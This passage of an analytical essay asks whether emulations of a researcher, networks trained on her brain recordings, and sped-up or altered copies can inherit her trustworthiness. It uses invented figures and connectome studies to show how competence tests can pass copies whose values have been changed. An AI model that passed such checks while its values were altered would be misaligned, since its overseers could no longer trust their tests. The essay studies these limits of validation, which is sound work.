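Faulty learning is much harder to notice. In the fly's centre for learning about smells, 5 to 10% of the cells of one type respond to any given smell. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted model, 68% responded, and they were largely the same cells for every smell. When the team trained the model on one smell, its response to a second smell weakened by just as much, even if the two had no receptors in common. Anyone who tested only the trained smell would have concluded that the model had learned normally. After the team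 reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the response to an unrelated smell weakened by only 13 to 28% as much as the response to the trained one. If one research group's data proved unreliable, an emulated Hannah with a fault like the unadjusted model's might become equally suspicious of every group's data.

Builders can hide the clumsy movement that a crude or missing body ought to cause. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked. Srinivas Turaga, who helped make the visual-system model, told The Transmitter that any random network might walk too if it were attached to the body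 the way Eon attached its own. Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, conceded that the company's fly was not a full copy and said he would prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by connecting brain and body through two fixed rules instead of a trained network. Their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% for a fly with randomly rewired connections. When they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached only 2%. So the real wiring and sensory feedback both mattered, although one of the fixed rules still supplied the stepping. *The cyborg fly* (2026) may suggest a similar division, since its full title states that reflexes survive engineered actuators but coordination needs stand-ins.

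Hannah's emulation would mostly read and write, so visitors might never see it walk. Randal Koene told Muehlhauser that an emulated person may need at least the perception of arms, legs and sight, though he didn't consider this a fundamental obstacle. Signals from inside the body could matter more for her work. If Hannah's unease about a suspicious result depends partly on a tight stomach, a copy without that sensation might read the same result calmly and pass over it.

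Scanning errors could be random or systematic. If the tracing software missed one synapse in a thousand at random (an invented rate), the emulation would lack 170 billion of Hannah's 170 trillion synapses. Neighbouring neurons might make up for many of these scattered gaps. Isolated memories and rarely used skills would probably suffer first, and only people who knew her well would notice. A systematic error could do more harm with less warning. In the fly map, software that identified transmitters from images mistook an inhibitory neuron for an excitatory one, so in the model a cell that should restrain the response to smells strengthens it. Minnick and colleagues could recognise the mistake because other researchers had studied that neuron in real flies, but nobody will have studied most of Hannah's neurons.

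If an emulation left out chemical signals, the errors would probably show first when circumstances changed. Eon Systems notes that a real fly responds differently to the same input depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or about to lay eggs. A visitor who spoke to Hannah's emulation on an ordinary afternoon might find nothing wrong, but the errors would appear when it was frightened, exhausted or ashamed. The drug studies suggest that its conduct could change along with its mood.

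The least noticeable fault might arise if the builders couldn't measure how Hannah's neurons behave and had to use typical settings for each type of cell. Typical settings don't always produce a typical brain. In the crab example, one invented animal had settings of 2 and 3, and the other had settings of 6 and 1. Both ran at a speed of 6, but their average settings, 4 and 2, would give a speed of 8. The builders would presumably notice that something was wrong and adjust the settings until the emulation worked. They might then have a sane, clever and articulate researcher with Hannah's memories and another person's temperament. New colleagues would have no reason to be suspicious, and old ones might attribute the difference to what she had been through.

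This fault will be hard to avoid. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and that electron microscopes show little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron behaves. *Mechanistic bridges* adds that very detailed simulations are much harder to fit to a particular subject than simpler whole-brain models.

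### Why assurance can drop suddenly

Brains contain too many loops for a 90% accurate emulation of Hannah to deserve nearly 90% of the trust placed in her. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found in 2025 that a connectome often doesn't determine the activity of a network with loops when the properties of its neurons are unknown.

A single loop is enough to show why. Suppose a group of neurons with activity x receives an outside input I and also feeds a fraction w of its own activity back to itself. The group multiplies everything it receives by a gain g. Its activity settles where

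x = g(I + wx), so x = gI / (1 − gw)

as long as gw is below 1. The connectome gives the builders an idea of w, but not of g. The table takes I = 1 and w = 0.5.

| True gain | True activity | Activity if the builders set the gain 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 9.4 |
| 1.8 | 18 | 198 |
| 1.9 | 38 | Never settles |

The same 10% error raises the activity by about a fifth in the first row and elevenfold in the third. In the last row, the activity grows until something outside the formula stops it. A real brain has many mechanisms that can stop this growth, but an emulation has only those its builders included.

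Minnick and colleagues' model contained a loop of this kind. A weak input switched on its silent smell cells, and about two thirds of them kept firing after the input stopped. The team traced this to a loop between two groups of neurons, then silenced the excitatory cells in one group, one type at a time. Silencing the most influential type lowered the share of active smell cells from 68% to 50%, and silencing any of the other ten hardly changed it. The separate effects added up to a predicted share of 40%, but silencing all eleven types together left only 3% active. A laboratory could therefore test each simplification in Hannah's emulation separately, find each one harmless, and still produce a very different person by combining them.

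Faults can also cancel out, and brains tolerate small ones well. So the emulation might behave like Hannah over a wide range of errors and change abruptly beyond it. The laboratory wouldn't know how close it was to that point unless it varied the uncertain settings and watched what happened.

### What a test of competence shows

Suppose the laboratory builds a partial emulation of Hannah, and it does well at reviewing a difficult set of papers. That suggests her skill survived, but the laboratory wants to know about her values, which the review didn't test.

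Bayes' rule shows how much the result is worth. All the numbers here are invented. Before the test, the laboratory gives her values an even chance (0.5) of having survived. A faithful copy passes with probability 0.95. Let q be the chance that a copy with altered values passes. After a pass,

P(values survived | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

| Chance that an altered copy passes (q) | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
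|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If altered copies pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the laboratory's confidence that the copy is unaltered only from 0.5 to 0.61, while a failure lowers it to 0.11. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. A pass is strong evidence only in the last row, where copies that have lost Hannah's values have nearly always lost her skill too.

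More papers may not help, because a copy with the skill to pass the first set will probably pass the next nine. If each set were an independent trial with q at 0.6, ten passes in a row would raise the laboratory's confidence to 99%. In the opposite extreme, 95% of faithful copies and 60% of altered copies pass every set, and the rest fail every set. The first pass would then raise the confidence to 61%, and the other nine would leave it there.

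Competence is evidence of values when the likely faults would ruin both. A badly misaligned scan would probably ruin both, because a brain wired largely at random couldn't review anything. Generic settings might change the values but leave the competence intact, since plenty of people with other values review papers well, so q could be close to 0.95. Missing chemical signals fall somewhere between these two cases. The laboratory therefore needs some idea of which faults its emulation is likely to have before it can choose a value for q.

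The way the builders repaired those faults also affects q. Suppose they replace a poorly understood process with a machine-learning component and train it until the whole emulation performs well. Because they can easily score performance but not Hannah's concern for awkward results, the training restores her skill whether or not it restores her concern. Copies that would have failed the test then pass it without being any more like her. A component trained to learn as effectively as Hannah's neurons might also learn differently from them, so the emulation could be just like her for half a minute but become less like her every week.

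So a better emulation can be more dangerous than a worse one. The next table is for a laboratory that relies on any copy that passes. The last column gives the chance that the laboratory relies on a copy with altered values, which is q times the chance that the values were altered.

| Emulation | Chance that values survive | Chance that an altered copy passes | Chance of relying on an altered copy |
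|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3% |

The crude emulation is nearly always wrong, but nobody relies on it because it produces gibberish. The middling one is coherent enough to be given the job, so moving from the first row to the second leaves the laboratory worse off unless its tests also improve.

### Warnings about early emulations

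The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition describes something like the middling emulation when it warns that an uploaded person might be in effect drunk or insane. It adds that incorrect update rules might even push an emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, where nobody could predict its behavior.

Of the two, the insane copy seems the smaller threat to Hannah's laboratory, provided that its insanity is obvious. A copy that was like someone on their third glass of wine could write fluent reviews all day while being slightly too sure of itself and too ready to let things go, and its employers might be slow to complain. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon warned that competition can cause values to be lost once people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that usually accompany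 them. She also warned that brains can quickly become inhuman once people start editing them. Builders repairing a partial emulation would be editing it, even if they meant only to restore the original.

When Salamon called brain emulation unstable, she mostly meant the world it would create, in which emulated researchers would soon design more advanced AI. She thought humanity's chances were probably better with emulation than without it, partly because emulations are better understood than other kinds of AI. That reason is weaker for a partial emulation. People know a lot about how other people behave, but a partial emulation could have a combination of faults that no person has ever had.

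One answer to these warnings is that builders would work up through flies, mice and perhaps monkeys before emulating Hannah, and would learn along the way which omissions matter. Another is that a partial emulation can be useful without anybody relying on its character. For example, it can serve two of the purposes Zanichelli and colleagues mention, scientific insight and the rapid testing of treatments. These are good reasons to continue the research, but neither would make the laboratory's first human copy any safer to rely on.

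Another objection is that partial emulations would mainly help people build ordinary AI. Salamon noted that emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three also speed up the development of brain-like AI. She left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more. Some opponents of emulation research go further and expect researchers to understand many of the brain's useful mechanisms, such as how the cortex learns, long before anyone can copy a whole person. AI developers could then build larger versions of those mechanisms and train them for whatever was profitable, producing systems that might have some of the brain's abilities but none of Hannah's values.

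Researchers already combine brain maps with machine learning on a small scale. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds a fly's wiring into the controller of a simulated body. This shows that the combination is possible, but not that it would make AI systems more capable. Brunton's worm-driven fly suggests that the performance may come mostly from the training rather than the wiring.

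Defenders of emulation reply that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. They add that researchers can read every internal value of a language model and still have no general theory of how it thinks, so access to every neuron may not reveal the brain's methods either. They also argue that some parts of the research may help safety more than they help AI developers. For example, a map of the brain regions behind innate drives might show how people come to care about one another, whereas anyone building a powerful AI would gain more from understanding how the cortex learns.

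The last reply is reasonable for mapping projects, but it gets weaker as a project approaches a usable copy of Hannah. An emulation needs accurate update rules to work for months, and those rules would interest AI developers most. Builders could leave them out and publish only a frozen emulation. This would reveal little to developers, but the emulation would forget anything new it read within hours.

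### Checking the copy against its original

Because scanning destroys the brain, the laboratory would have to gather its evidence about Hannah in advance.

The laboratory could ask her several hundred questions while she is alive and put the same questions to the emulation later. Asking her some of them twice, months apart, would show how much her own answers vary, and the laboratory could then check whether the emulation's answers differ from hers by more than that. But a faithful emulation would remember the questions, so it might match her answers by recalling them rather than by using her judgment. An imitator's makers can avoid this problem by keeping her answers out of its training, but an emulation's builders can't easily remove her memory of giving them.

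The laboratory could write the questions in matched pairs, give Hannah one from each pair and save the other for the copy. It could then no longer compare individual answers, only overall patterns, such as how often each spots a planted flaw or recommends publishing a result that would embarrass a friend. Comparing patterns takes many more questions. Suppose Hannah recommends publication in 90 of her 100 cases and the copy in 82 of its 100. Even if both had the same tendency, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

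Recordings of Hannah's brain activity would offer a more direct comparison, provided the builders hadn't already used them to set the model's parameters. Passive recordings often don't determine those parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that disturb particular neurons and record the effects. Surgeons can do this in people only on a small scale. Recording 10,000 of Hannah's neurons would cover about one in every 8.6 million.

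A close match on those neurons would show that the emulation reproduced her brain's activity at the recorded sites for the minutes or hours of the recording. The comparison could expose a gross error in the forward dynamics, but the laboratory would learn very little from it about slow changes in her synapses or about regions without electrodes.

Koene suggested to Muehlhauser that researchers break a piece of neural tissue into small subsystems, work out what each one does, and check that together they reproduce the function of the whole. He also pointed to work on artificial replacements for parts of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Such a device allows a comparison while the person is still alive. If a model of one small region replaced the real one and Hannah carried on as before, that would be some evidence that the model was good enough. It would not be conclusive because,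 as Koene noted, brains can work around damage. The rest of her brain might be compensating for flaws in the model, and a full emulation would have no original tissue to do that.

The remaining option is to validate the method instead of the copy. Researchers could study the temperament of individual mice, scan them, and check whether each emulation behaves more like its own mouse than like the others. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field still has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, so somebody would first have to decide how closely the behavior must match. This work would have to come before Hannah's scan, because the builders couldn't go back to measure a molecule they later learned they needed.

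A method that failed 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding thirty times out of thirty. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row, and they would still have to assume that what works for mice also works for people.

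## Copies trained on brain recordings

Hannah's laboratory could also record her brain while she works and train a network on the recordings. She would survive the process, and the network would have more to learn from than her words. Gwern Branwen describes this middle way in *WBE and DRL* and credits the idea to a Reddit user called starspawn0. He thinks people wrongly assume the only options are building AI from scratch and reproducing a particular brain neuron by neuron.

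### Brain activity as a training signal

Several devices could supply the recordings. An eye tracker records where someone looks, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) measure electrical activity, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In Branwen's simplest example, a network learns to predict where people look while they drive or play a video game, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch which parts of a scene matter.

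His more ambitious version trains the network's insides:

1. Show the same images to many people and record each person's brain activity.
2. Pick one person's recordings and run the same images through the network.
3. Adjust the network slightly, so that its internal activity gets closer to that person's.
4. Repeat with the next person.

For a copy of Hannah, the laboratory could use only her recordings and replace the images with research papers. It could add the recordings to the imitator's usual training formula:

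L(θ) = −Σ log p(next word | words so far; θ) + λ Σ ‖W h(θ) − r‖²

The first sum is unchanged. In the second, r is her recorded brain activity at some moment, h is the network's internal activity at the same point in the paper, and W is a linear map between them, which training also adjusts. The number λ sets how much the recordings count.

The second sum gives the network something to match while Hannah is silent. She might read a paper for an hour and then write only "unconvincing", but a scanner that takes an image every two seconds would produce 1,800 images in that time, each with tens of thousands of voxels. Many of these numbers are noisy or redundant, but they are recorded while she forms her opinion. A network that judged papers by their authors' names could produce the right word, but it would struggle to match brain activity that changes when she reaches a weak control experiment.

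Training a copy to match brain recordings rules out many wrong mechanisms, but a network can contain the right information without using it. The discussion of causal abstraction described two small circuits, only the first of which uses B₁ and B₂ to reach its answer. If training also required the circuits to match recordings of B₂, the second would fail, because no linear map can produce B₂ from its two internal values. But if someone added a part that calculates B₂ and has no effect on the answer, the second circuit would match every recording and still reach its answers the same way as before.

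Branwen treats each brain as a variation on a generic algorithm and hopes the network will learn that algorithm, rather than copy a particular person. He also suggests using brain activity directly as a reward where people find it hard to explain their reactions, as with moral judgments or feelings of fairness. A network trained this way on many people might acquire typical human reactions, but the laboratory chose Hannah for her unusual honesty. Branwen admits that for most tasks a simpler method with more ordinary data probably works better.

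### Giving the network older and older recordings

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposes using brain recordings as an input to the network rather than as a target. The network receives the brain activity of Hannah, the person being copied, and predicts what she will do next. This is meant to make prediction so easy that training doesn't favour a network that only acts like her.

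The obvious danger is that it becomes too easy. Just before Hannah types a word, her brain has already chosen it, and the network could learn to read the choice from the regions that control her fingers. It would then predict her superbly and know nothing about how she decides. Wyeth's remedy is to make the recordings steadily more out of date during training. With activity from a minute ago, the network has to work out what she has thought since. In symbols, it learns

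p(aₜ | brain activity up to t − d, everything she has seen and heard up to t)

where aₜ is her action at time t, and the developers gradually increase the delay d.

For the two-state source that stood for Hannah in a long meeting, an observer who can see the current state has only two possible beliefs. If the observer sees each state d steps late, along with every symbol since, there are d + 2 possible beliefs, so a one-step delay gives three and a nine-step delay gives eleven. To form these beliefs, the observer has to apply the source's own rule for moving between states, which is what Wyeth wants the network to learn. But as the delay grows, the observer becomes more like the one that could only count zeros. The developers would need a delay long enough that Hannah hasn't yet made her choice and short enough that she is still easy to predict, and nobody has shown that such a delay exists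 for people's decisions.

Wyeth considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. Suppose the recordings are ten minutes old and Tom has since walked in with new results. Unless the network also receives what Tom said, it must predict Tom to predict Hannah. Training would therefore need a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how hard that would be to arrange.

He also insists that developers start with an untrained network. If they fine-tuned a large language model, the copy might begin with much more ability than Hannah, which would be dangerous if the other precautions failed. This restriction makes training harder, because today's imitators get most of their competence from general text. Hannah's network would have to learn English, statistics and everything else from recordings of her alone.

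Once the copy works alone, no living brain supplies fresh data, so after six months its newest recording is six months old. To train for a delay that long, the laboratory would need recordings that cover many six-month periods, and two years of continuous recording contain only four that don't overlap. Wyeth accepts that running the copy for long would require a better theory of how systems that keep learning generalise. In a comment he mentions a much easier use, in which a copy that runs for only twenty seconds warns its original that she is about to take a reasoning step she will soon regret. Fresh recordings could correct that copy as often as necessary.

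### A model of mouse vision

Animal experiments give some idea of how well networks trained on recordings perform in unfamiliar situations. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice. The mice watched more than 900 minutes of video in total while a microscope recorded about 66,000 neurons. The network predicted each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's gaze direction, running and pupil size. It used the same core for all eight mice, and a small readout for each neuron turned the core's output into a prediction.

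The researchers then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to four new mice. They scored the predictions by correlation with the real responses, scaled so that 1 is the noise ceiling. On new videos, the median score passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed over an hour.

The network also worked on images unlike any in its training, including still photographs, flashing dots and patterns of moving noise. For drifting striped patches, its correlation passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse, while the networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. This is evidence that training on brain recordings can produce a model that works on inputs unlike its training data, at least in vision. But a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation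 that a perfect model could explain (0.65² ≈ 0.42).

Recordings also carry some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to a mouse whose cortex other researchers later mapped with an electron microscope. Using only the readout settings, they could identify a neuron's type among eleven possibilities 32% of the time, compared with 9% by guessing. The model's core, however, is made of standard machine-learning components and doesn't copy the mouse's wiring.

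In another study of mouse vision, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers recorded neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict the responses, used it to generate new images and showed those to the same neurons. Hannah's laboratory could run a similar test while she was alive, but the builders of an emulation couldn't. The laboratory could use its network to write papers predicted to produce a particular response in her brain, then have her read them in the scanner.

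Wang and colleagues' mice had their heads fixed in place and only had to watch. The model covers only parts of the visual system, so it leaves out what the mouse wants. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that such models are static snapshots assembled from several animals. They expect a model that learns, or one that represents a particular individual, to need more data.

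### Models tuned on human brain data

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried something closer to the laboratory's plan with speech models in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They used scans of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They took existing models from three families and trained a separate copy for each listener to predict activity in 30,000 to 50,000 voxels.

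In two of the three families, the tuned models predicted activity in the brain's language regions about 30% better than before tuning, on material they hadn't trained on. The third family didn't improve significantly. The improvement depended on using scans that matched the stories, since tuning on shuffled scans made the predictions worse. The tuned models also did better at recognising speech and at several other language tasks. One family got slightly better at recognising emotion in a voice, and the other two got slightly worse.

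A later experiment suggests that little of this is specific to one person. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned one model on three people, with about 16 hours of stories each. For people it had never seen, the joint model needed only a fifth of the usual data to match the untuned model's best predictions. With all the data, its predictions were up to 50% better. It also did better than models tuned on a single person, even for the three people who supplied the training data. Extra data probably helps average out the noise in fMRI, but pooling would not have worked so well if the models had mainly been learning individual quirks.

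*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) likewise trains one model per listener and then averages the results. Hannah's laboratory would need to know whether each model resembles its own listener more than it resembles the others, which an average can't show. The improvements at language tasks also may not require brain recordings. On two such tasks, Moussa and Toneva's joint model performed about as well as a speech model tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model.

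Several groups have trained image classifiers using recordings from animal brains, then tested whether this made them harder to fool with altered pictures. Mineault and colleagues collected the results, some of which appear here.

| Recordings used | Test pictures | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 mouse neurons | Random noise added | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 macaque neurons | Slightly altered to fool the network | 9.6% to 20.9% |
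| 102 macaque neurons, used to design the network's first stage | Strongly altered to fool the network | 18.1% to 37.1% |

These gains look impressive partly because the ordinary networks had no defence against such pictures. Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation with a fairer comparison, using a "teacher" network that was already hard to fool in place of the brain. With little training data, a student network that learned only the right answers got 45% of the altered examples right. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity got 62%, and one trained directly on altered examples got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a second simulation with real photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity.

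This is discouraging for a copy of Hannah based on brain scans, which are very noisy. Each fMRI voxel also averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Mineault and colleagues note that many different models can explain such data equally well. The laboratory would have the same problem choosing among models that an emulation's builders have when they guess unmeasured settings.

### Distilling a finished emulation

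If the laboratory ever had a working emulation of Hannah, it could train a less computationally demanding network to match it. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work might need only about a thousandth of the computation of a detailed simulation, so the trained network could need far less computation than the emulation. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the network could learn each region from its simulated firing. If it could learn only from the emulation's outward behaviour, it would get far less information per hour, and training would require much more computation.

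An emulation would provide better training data than a living brain, because researchers could read every simulated neuron without noise and change any of them. They could then train the network to reproduce the effects of those changes. This would expose a part that calculates B₂ but connects to nothing, because changing it would have no effect on the output.

According to the memo, distillation would probably work at a reasonable cost for the next few seconds of a person's responses. Whether it would work for the development of her thoughts, memories and beliefs over months is much less certain, because the network may need examples of such development, which can only be produced by running the emulation for that long. At human speed and the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, one example covering six months of continuous experience (about 4,380 hours) would cost about $175 million, and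 the network would probably need many. The memo also raises a moral concern, since each example would put an emulated person through months of life to produce training data.

Training on shorter stretches would take less computation, but small errors could then accumulate, as they do in other imitators. The distilled network would also inherit the emulation's faults and add its own, so the laboratory would have a third reason to trust the copy less, in addition to its doubts about Hannah and the emulation.

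### What the recordings leave out

Training a network on recordings of Hannah's brain pushes it towards sharing the parts of her mechanism that the recordings capture, but leaves the rest to guesswork. Byrnes argues that this is a serious problem for copying motivation, which he thinks depends heavily on pain, hunger, hormones and other signals from the body. The nervous system handles many of these signals in places that are hard to record, such as the insular and cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the spinal cord.

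Byrnes concedes that learning might fill some of the gaps, since language models have learned something from text alone about how people think. How much the recordings miss also depends on the device. An fMRI scanner can coarsely record deep brain regions that scalp electrodes largely miss. However, Moussa and colleagues tuned their models on regions for language and hearing, so the training did not reward matching the regions Byrnes has in mind.

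Brain recordings can also miss memories. If Hannah never thinks about a certain childhood quarrel while the laboratory is recording her, the quarrel won't appear in the data. Byrnes points out that such a memory could be recovered only by examining her synapses. Yet the memory might still affect how she treats a colleague who asks her to keep quiet.

Better equipment won't close these gaps soon. According to Mineault and colleagues, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years, and recordings of 10,000 neurons should be common by 2035. At that rate, recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 120 years more after that. Optical imaging is improving much faster, but the method Wang and colleagues used required genetically modified mice with a window cut into the skull.

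Training a copy on recordings could therefore justify a limited kind of inherited trust. The laboratory could say that, for the brain regions it recorded and the kinds of work Hannah did during recording, the network contains much of the same information as her brain. To support this, it could hold back some recordings from training and check whether the network predicts them. Suppose a network that shares her way of judging papers would pass this test with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't would pass with probability 0.3 (both numbers are invented). If the laboratory had put the chance that the network shares her way of judging at 10%, a pass would raise it to about 23%. That is a useful improvement on the evidence from agreement about familiar questions, but the laboratory would still need to intervene inside the network to find out whether the network uses the information.

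The laboratory would also have very few recordings of the conduct it cares about most. If Hannah has to decide twice a year (another invented figure) whether to report an awkward result, a year of recording would capture two of these decisions among about 2,000 hours of reading, writing and meetings. The laboratory could stage more such decisions, but Hannah would be lying in a scanner or wearing electrodes, so the recordings would show how she decides when she knows somebody is watching.

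## Speeding up, modifying and selecting copies

A laboratory with a good emulation of Hannah would soon want it to produce more than she could. It could run the emulation faster, alter it to make it cleverer, or make many versions and keep the most productive one. Any of these would weaken inherited trust, even if the emulation started as a perfect copy. Running the copy faster breaks premise 4 of the argument for trusting it, because it then meets situations that Hannah's record doesn't cover. Altering the copy breaks premise 3, because it no longer runs Hannah's mechanism. Selecting among versions also breaks premise 3, though less obviously, because the versions might closely resemble her on average, but the laboratory would pick one for being different.

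### How fast an emulation could run

Early writers on emulation expected emulations to run much faster than people. Salamon imagined them running 100 or 1,000 times faster, so that a project four years ahead of its rivals would have up to four thousand years to work on safety. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, expected them to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. According to the book's chapter *Variations*, the first emulations would run near human speed, and most would soon run within a factor of four of that typical speed.

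The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition puts the limit much lower, at about five times human speed. It estimates that an emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. The model brain advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish a step before any of them can begin the next. To run at N times human speed, the chips must complete each step in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds per step. That fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed, with some time left to exchange signals, but not within the 10 microseconds available at ten times.

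More chips would shorten the calculations but raise the cost. Beyond 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in less time than a message takes to cross the network and back, so extra chips wouldn't help. The largest simulation so far, which used simplified neurons, needed about two minutes for each second of brain activity. Hanson assumed hardware designed for emulation, which might eventually raise that speed limit, but the first emulation of Hannah would probably have to run on hardware closer to the memo's chips.

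Even a fivefold speed-up would be tempting, because it would cut the cost of an hour of the emulation's thinking from $40,000 to $8,000. Memory determines the number of chips, so the laboratory would pay the same $40,000 an hour at any speed up to the limit. Five copies running side by side at normal speed would also do five years of work in a year, and each would live through only one year. But they would need five times as many chips, and they couldn't replace one faster researcher on a problem where each idea depends on the last.

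### What the extra years would do

Subjective time is the amount of experience a copy has lived through, as opposed to clock time outside. If the emulation runs continuously, its subjective time is its speed multiplied by the clock time. The third column of the table shows how long, in subjective time, it would wait for Hannah's colleague Tom if he left work at six in the evening and returned at eight the next morning.

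| Speed | Subjective time in one year | Wait for Tom overnight | Clock time needed to live 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 14 hours | 26 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 3 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 2 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 19 months | 9 or 10 days |

Researchers have followed changes in the same adults' values for about 26 years at most. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that all the values they measured kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Many psychologists had believed that values settle in early adulthood. As people got older, they cared more about others' welfare and about order and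 tradition, and less about their own success and power.

Most of this would be good for a laboratory that wanted honest research, although greater respect for order might make Hannah slower to contradict a senior colleague. But individuals' values change more than the averages show. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe an Australian study that measured adults' values twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, and only 0.26 for power. Imprecise questionnaires probably account for some of the apparent change.

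Hannah's colleagues might also underestimate how much her personality would change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, and they rated the main personality traits as more fixed than nearly everything else. But in data from 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changes over the lifespan were about as large as changes in life satisfaction, health and income, and often larger.

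It is hard to say how such changes add up over a very long life. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* reports correlations between medical students' earlier and later personality scores of about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students all kept their positions relative to one another. At least two simple models fit these figures, with t counting three-year periods:

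- Stable core: r(t) = 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.375ᵗ. About half of what the questionnaire measures never changes, and the rest fades quickly.
- Steady drift: r(t) = 0.83 × 0.825ᵗ. Everything drifts, and the factor of 0.83 comes from imprecise measurement.

After thirty years, the first model still gives a correlation of 0.49. In the second, the true correlation has fallen to 0.825¹⁰, or about 0.15, and it keeps falling. Medical students are also younger than Hannah and probably change faster. The laboratory therefore can't tell from six years of data whether most of her character would survive for thirty. At 1,000 times human speed, the emulation would reach thirty years in eleven days.

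Longer studies are scarce. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies tracking adults' values have lasted three years or less. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, went back to people whose teachers had rated them 63 years earlier, but only 174 of the original 1,208 took part. No study can follow anyone for a thousand years. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger ones. This is a guess based on an analogy with other complex systems, which become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment. At 1,000 times human speed, three subjective centuries would pass in under four months.

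The human studies may not even describe the emulation's first decades, because it would live under different conditions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three possible causes of value change in adults: social events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and personal events such as marriage or retirement. In five subjective years, Hannah's emulation would see only one year of news. It might have no ageing body, and would experience only the personal events its virtual surroundings allowed.

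Isolation could change the emulation even if it lived no longer than a person. At five times human speed, it would experience five months between monthly talks with Tom. Its views could become odd in that time with nobody to question them. The laboratory could slow the emulation down for conversations or give it companions that run at the same speed, but companions copied from Hannah would share most of her blind spots. There is no direct evidence about how such isolation would affect an emulation, so the laboratory would have to start with short runs and look for changes.

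An imitator with fixed parameters doesn't age, however fast it writes. But speed lets it take more steps before anyone checks its work, so there are more opportunities for one mistake to lead to another.

### Altering the copy

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how engineers might improve emulations by experiment. They could change the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most changes would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The engineers would delete the failures and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. They could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and keep the ones that did best.

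Even a successful alteration makes the copy less like the person whose record supports the trust. Hannah's colleagues know how she behaves when an experiment embarrasses a friend, but not how she would behave with twice the working memory. Most of her record might still apply if the alteration affected only her memory, but brains aren't built from separate modules that an engineer can upgrade one at a time. Salamon compared them to "spaghetti code", programmers' slang for software in which changing one part can break another. The memo adds that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention than the minor chemical changes that already alter personality.

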